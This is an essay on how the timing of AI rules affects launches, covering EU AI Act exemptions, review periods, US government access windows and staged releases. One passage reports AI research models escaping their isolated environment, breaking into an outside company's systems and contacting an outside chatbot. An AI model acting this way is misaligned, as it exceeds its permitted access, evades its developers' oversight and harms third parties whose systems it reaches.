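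The EU's rule on marking AI-generated content has a short exemption for older systems. The European Commission had proposed six months, until 2 February 2027, according to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, but legislators allowed four. AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, notes in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* that the extra time does not apply to the other transparency duties, such as those for systems that talk directly to people. Anthropic added its text watermark to three older models on 3 November 2026, a month before the exemption ended. That is only one company, but it brought older models into compliance within months, whereas the two-year exemption for general-purpose models will outlast many of the models it covers.

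An expiry date also creates a second deadline. Developers who have not prepared by then must withdraw their products or persuade legislators to extend the exemption, as European makers of medical devices did. The risk is smaller for a simple technical duty such as watermarking, because developers don't have to queue for an outside certifier's approval.

### Duties that apply for as long as a product is on sale

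A law can remove the advantage of an early launch by applying to all products from the same date, including those already on sale. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016, took this approach. From 25 May 2018 it covered companies that had handled personal data for decades as well as new ones, so a company could not avoid the rules by starting a service before that date.

Some companies left the market instead. The Los Angeles Times, the Chicago Tribune and several other American newspapers blocked readers in Europe on the day the regulation began to apply. The companies had had two years to prepare, but their European readers probably brought in too little money to justify the work.

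If the AI Act's high-risk duties worked like this, a hiring system launched on 1 December 2027 would have to comply one day later. If compliance cost $2 million a year, the developer would save about $5,500 by launching a day early. In the model, doing so costs $25,000, so no developer would launch early to save on compliance.

Applying new rules to older products can make a lot of work fall due at once. The EU's medical device rules required every older device to pass a new assessment, and there weren't enough certifiers. Some older AI systems also lack records that nobody can now recreate. Legislators could require developers to test and monitor these older systems but excuse them from reconstructing training records. This would follow Shavell's distinction between precautions that a firm installs once and those it must repeat. It still wouldn't cover copies of open-weight models, since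 their developers can't withdraw them.

### A cut-off on the day of the announcement

Kaplow's preferred form of exemption covers only products that existed before the government acted, which leaves nobody time to hurry.

Part of the US Clean Air Act works almost like this. Under its performance standards for new factories and power plants, which are separate from New Source Review, a plant counts as new if construction starts after EPA publishes a proposed standard, even though the final standard may come years later. An owner therefore can't avoid the standard by starting to build while EPA is still reviewing public comments.

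The drawback is uncertainty during those years. EPA proposed a carbon dioxide limit for new power plants in April 2012, withdrew it, and published a different proposal in January 2014. The final limit came in 2015 and applied to plants begun after the January 2014 proposal. A company deciding in 2013 whether to build a coal plant could not know what limit it would face, if any.

EU legislators could have used this approach when they postponed the high-risk duties. The final law could have kept the later start for everyone but limited the permanent exemption to systems already on sale on 19 November 2025, when the Commission published its proposal. A hiring system launched in November 2027 would then have had to comply that December, so its developer would have gained nothing by hurrying.

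However, AI proposals can change a great deal before they become law. The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, in April 2021, had no duties for general-purpose models, so a cut-off date in 2021 would have had no meaning for them. Developers may also hear about a proposal before it is official and act early, although a rumour gives them less reason to do so than a date in the law. CMS wrote that the November 2025 proposal did not contain a blanket one-year delay, "contrary to earlier expectations".

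### Exempting less with each launch

When a new rule exempts existing products, its effect depends heavily on what the law counts as one product. In England, when the government tightened energy standards for new homes in the past, a housebuilder who had submitted plans and started work on one house could usually build the rest of the site to the old standard. On a large estate, the builder could still be selling homes years later that were less efficient than the current rules required.

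The government changed this when it tightened the standards again in June 2022, so that laying one set of foundations no longer exempted hundreds of houses. A builder who had submitted plans in time still had a year to start work, but each building had to be started by 15 June 2023 to qualify for the old standards.

Builders responded by starting more houses, so housing starts in England jumped in the second quarter of 2023, just before the deadline, and dropped sharply in the next. Rising interest rates were also hurting the housing market, which could explain some of the drop but not the jump. Narrowing the exemption did not prevent bunching, but it made the exemption more expensive to get, because a builder had to dig foundations for every exempt house.

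The AI Act's exemption for high-risk systems resembles England's old rule for whole sites, since one sale before the cut-off date protects all later ones. Legislators could instead protect only the copies that customers already had on that date. Suppose a developer expects to sell hiring software to 200 employers and the exemption is worth $25,000 for each, or $5 million in total. If only four employers have the software by the cut-off date, the narrower exemption is worth $100,000, and the window for early launches shrinks from 14 days to two.

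The developer would then have a reason to sign up customers before the date, much as hauliers bought trucks early. If the software was already finished and tested, that would be less dangerous than rushing the design. But regulators would have to decide what counts as one copy of an online service. If an employer with 50 users adds another 5,000 after the cut-off, the law would need to specify whether the new users are part of the old sale.

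The same choice exists for general-purpose models. If the Commission treated each important new version as a separate model, releasing a model early would protect its developer less. But the developer would have to write more documents, and might put off small safety improvements to avoid triggering new duties.

### Phasing in by share of sales

American car rules have often applied to a growing share of each manufacturer's sales. Under standards that began in 2004, a quarter of a company's new cars and lighter trucks had to meet the new limits in the first year, half in the second, three quarters in the third and all in 2007. Manufacturers didn't have to change every model at once, so they could start with the easiest ones and use what they learned on the others.

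Phasing in a rule also spreads out the testing. In the earlier example, there were 600 product versions and test facilities could handle 40 a month, so 120 versions had no approval when the single deadline arrived after a year. If companies had to get approval for a quarter of their versions each year, the facilities would have 150 to test in that time, which is less than four months' work.

The truck standard of 2007 shows that a phase-in must cover the expensive part of the change. Its limit on nitrogen oxides applied to half of each manufacturer's new engines from 2007 and to all of them from 2010. Many manufacturers averaged their results, as the rule allowed, and built most of their engines to a limit about halfway between the old and new ones. But the soot limit, which generally required a filter, applied to every new engine in 2007, so buyers who wanted to avoid the filter still had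 a reason to buy early, and many probably did.

This method suits companies with many products better than companies with few. A software company with 20 high-risk systems could bring five into compliance each year. A start-up with one system can't spread the work out this way, and OpenAI and Anthropic release only a few major models a year. The company with 20 systems could also start with its least-used products and leave the one that ranks millions of job applicants until last. Measuring progress by the number of people affected instead of the number of systems would reduce that problem, but it would require data that regulators don't normally have.

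### Credits for complying early

Under the 2007 truck standard, manufacturers also earned credits for selling compliant engines before the deadline. These credits let them sell some engines of the older type after it. A company with a compliant engine ready in 2006 therefore had a reason to sell it immediately instead of waiting.

Credits can postpone the full benefit of a standard for years. The truck maker Navistar used banked credits to keep selling engines that emitted more nitrogen oxides than the 2010 limit allowed. By 2012 it was running out of credits, and EPA issued an interim rule that let it pay a penalty of up to $1,919 per engine instead. Competitors that had met the limit sued, and a court threw out the rule because EPA had not first given the public notice and a chance to comment.

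An AI regulator could give a developer six more months to document one old system for each other system it brought into compliance early. The Commission offered a looser reward of this kind when it promised to be patient with companies that signed its code of practice. But the risks of different AI systems are hard to trade against each other. One gram of nitrogen oxides does about as much harm as another emitted in the same place, so EPA could add and subtract emissions. There is no similar unit for comparing a well-tested credit-scoring tool with an untested medical device. To be safe, exchanges would have to be limited to a narrow group of similar products.

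### Waiting until the standards are ready

In November 2025, the Commission proposed starting the high-risk duties only after companies had technical guidance. CMS explains that the Commission would have to confirm that standards, common specifications or its own guidelines were available. The duties would begin six months later for stand-alone systems and 12 months later for embedded ones. Confirmation on 1 March 2027, for example, would have meant start dates of 1 September 2027 and 1 March 2028. Without confirmation, the duties would still have started on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

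Legislators dropped the trigger and kept the two latest dates as fixed deadlines. The Council adopted the law on 29 June 2026, and Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* describes its publication on 24 July as "at the very last minute". The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original duties would have begun, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. A trigger in the original Act could have avoided this rush, because late standards would have postponed the duties automatically.

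The trigger would have addressed the unclear duties but not the incentive to rush. If the cut-off date for older systems had moved with the trigger, developers would have had six months' notice of the new date. That is far longer than the two weeks by which a developer in the model might bring a launch forward, so they would have had time to beat the cut-off. A floating date would also have made long-term planning harder, so a developer might have hurried even more once the notice came.

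Companies can also have a reason to delay a trigger. Industry experts help write European technical standards, and a company whose duties start only when a standard is finished benefits from every extra round of comments. The proposed latest dates would have limited that benefit, but the duties could then have started before the standards were finished, as they still can under the fixed dates.

### A guaranteed period for review

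Unlike these other rules, a minimum review period leaves the advantage of an early launch in place, but it prevents the developer from shortening outside testing to make up for lost days.

American merger law has used such a period since 1976. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and then wait, normally for 30 days, before completing it. Officials can end the wait early if the merger looks harmless, or extend it by demanding more documents. If officials still have questions near the end of the 30 days, the buyer can withdraw its notice and file again, which starts a new period. Companies often prefer this to a long investigation.

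EPA's 90-day reviews of new chemicals showed that a review period helps only if reviewers have something useful to examine. An outside AI tester would need access to a nearly final model, enough computing power and answers from the developer's staff. The tester might achieve little even in 90 days if the interface blocks most of the test questions.

The EU's code of practice comes closest to setting a minimum testing period for AI, with a guideline of at least 20 business days for most evaluations. A law could require developers to give independent testers the final model at least four weeks before release. To launch on 1 December 2027, a developer would have to hand over its model by 3 November. Competitors would face the same rule, so no developer would fall behind by giving testers enough time.

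A developer that brings a launch forward by 14 days to beat the cut-off date, and can't shorten the outside review, would still have to take all 14 days from building the model or from its own tests. Outside testers might then receive a worse model. A uniform four-week wait would also delay small changes and urgent repairs, so the rule would need a faster route for models that clearly add no dangerous abilities.

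### The American access periods

Recent American proposals have offered government reviewers different amounts of time. The table compares them with the European guideline.

| Scheme | Time for review | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier version of the US executive order, May 2026 | 90 days | The White House shortened it before signing |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Up to 30 days | Voluntary |
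| US Senate bill | 45 days | Opponents blocked it in September 2026 |
| EU code of practice | At least 20 business days in most cases | Guideline for companies that sign |

The cut from 90 days to 30 followed pressure from industry. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico describing the final text as "the AI industry's latest victory" against heavier federal oversight. The Senate bill would have given reviewers 45 days, which is longer than the order allows but half of the original 90.

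Under the executive order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified test of hacking ability and consulting other officials first. Developers can then give government experts access to the model. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, they can also work with the government to choose which trusted partners get it next.

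The 30 days are a maximum. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that the order doesn't require companies to wait the full month or to hold back a model until the reviewers have finished. A company could give access for five days, launch on the sixth and still comply with the order. The limit therefore protects the developer's schedule more than the reviewers' time. It is roughly 21 working days, about as long as the minimum that the European code recommends.

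GPT-5.6 is the clearest case of a government review delaying a release. OpenAI announced on 26 June 2026 that it was delaying the full launch at the government's request. It had already shown officials its plans and what the models could do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6* (2026). The full launch followed 13 days later, on 9 July.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran the review, and two cabinet secretaries and the national cyber director were also involved. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington and that chief executive Sam Altman said the company made "many changes" during the talks. The delay was therefore more than a formality, although the public can't tell whether the changes made the model safer or mainly concerned who could use it.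 OpenAI called the evaluations before general release its most extensive to date, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 AI model family* (2026).

The order's access scheme did not directly cause this delay. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that the government had not finished designing the scheme when it made the request. The scheme also did not directly cause the restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the government imposed through export controls. No company is publicly known to have moved a release because of the voluntary 30-day period itself.

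OpenAI objected to making this kind of government access process "the long-term default". The process gave companies no published timetable, no list of tests to pass and no deadline for officials to answer. A minimum period with a clear end would have guaranteed reviewers time and let OpenAI plan. But the government would have lost some flexibility, because a fixed period can be too short to assess an unexpected danger.

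### Extending the clock for late evidence

When important evidence arrives near the end of a fixed review period, the reviewer must either decide without studying it properly or miss the deadline. American drug regulation handles this by adding time to the review.

The FDA and the drug industry changed the review clock when Congress renewed the user-fee programme in 2012. For most new drugs, the six-month and 10-month clocks now start about 60 days after the company applies, once the FDA has checked that the application is complete enough to review. This gives reviewers two more months. Major new data from the company can also extend the deadline by three months at any point in the review, whereas previously the data had to arrive in the last three months. The FDA can grant only one extension in each round of review, so a company cannot postpone a decision repeatedly.

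A deadline still creates pressure after it has been extended. In January 2021 the FDA added three months to its review of Biogen's Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm after the company sent more information. The agency approved the drug on the day of the new deadline, 7 June, although outside advisers had found the evidence of benefit unconvincing. The approval might have been just as controversial without a deadline, but the date fits the older pattern of last-minute decisions. The studies linking FDA deadlines to safety problems cover drugs approved before the 2012 changes, so they can't show whether the extra time helped.

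In AI testing, a new version of the model is usually what arrives late. Apollo Research, for example, received its last version of Claude Opus 4.6 ten days before the launch on 5 February 2026. If a rule had guaranteed testers 14 days with that version, the earliest launch date would have been 9 February, or 23 February if the rule had guaranteed four weeks. Apollo might then have had time for some of the experiments it said it needed.

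Such a rule could discourage useful repairs. A developer that finds a flaw two days before launch may leave it unfixed if a fix restarts a four-week waiting period. Legislators could allow a short extension for a narrow fix and a full one for further training, but testers would need a way to verify that the fix was as narrow as the developer said. Launches could also cluster at the end of each extension, just as drug approvals rise again at the FDA's extended deadlines.

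### Releases that depend on evidence

A developer can also make a release depend on test results rather than a fixed number of days. In the economic model, this prevents the developer from skipping a required test to launch earlier, however much the exemption is worth.

OpenAI described a system of this kind in its *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026. The company divides a model's life into research, use by its own staff and public release. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage.

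The evidence required depends on the stage. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolating the model and watching what it does. Before staff can use the model for ordinary work, where it may have access to the internet and the company's code, testers check whether it tries to get around security limits. They also replay records of past programming work to see how it behaves. Public release requires further safety tests, including external tests for the most capable models.

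OpenAI tightened these requirements after one of its research models escaped its isolated environment in July 2026 and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and feedback) on hold until it had "more evidence of alignment", according to a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. Alignment means that the model behaves as its developers intend. On 20 September, another research model found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added new barriers.

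These pauses show that a leading company can stop work in response to evidence, at least for a while. They had less visible effect on releases. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, about two weeks after announcing the first pause, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September, during the second. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. That level required OpenAI to add stronger safeguards but did not prevent the model's release. The pauses may have delayed Astra, but OpenAI has not published an earlier planned date for comparison.

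The main weakness is that the company judges its own evidence. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group recommends which safeguards a model needs, but the company's leaders can reject the recommendation. A board committee oversees the decision. Leaders who have promised investors a launch in September have a reason to accept weak evidence in August, regardless of the written procedure.

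The standard of proof is also unsettled. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing the most advanced reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be "safety cases", the detailed arguments that the aviation and nuclear industries use to show that a risk is acceptable. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and said AI models would be harder to assess with the same rigour because each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour.

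Outside assessors could make the evidence more reliable. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce as the first groups to examine the company's models and safeguards from inside. The arrangement includes a secure workplace on site, discussions with employees and rules for settling disputes. Assessors who are already there while a model is in training don't have to learn everything in the week before its launch, though they still have no legal power to stop the launch.

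A law could require evidence of this kind before every release and have an independent body judge it. That law would also need an application date, and legislators would again have to decide what to do about older models. They could avoid another rush by also requiring developers to review models already on sale, starting with the most capable.

### A new deadline for hiring auditors

Independent review now has its own deadline. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. By the same date, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to hold a board committee meeting by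 then to review its compliance.

The companies had made their underlying commitments in September without dates. The White House published the dates on 3 December, which left four weeks to hire an auditor. The pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for finishing an audit.

This deadline gives companies no reason to release a model early, because the commitment binds the company and doesn't exempt older models. The more likely harm is that companies will choose auditors in a hurry. A company has to find a group with the right skills, check for conflicts of interest, and agree on what the auditor may see and publish. Few groups have experience with the most advanced models, and six companies now need an auditor in the same month. The groups already working inside OpenAI may be the best qualified, but some would be auditing a company that controls their access.

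The White House could have set separate dates for agreeing on the scope of an audit, giving the auditor access and publishing the first results. As things stand, a company can meet the deadline by signing a narrow contract on 30 December, and its auditor might not examine a model until well into 2027.
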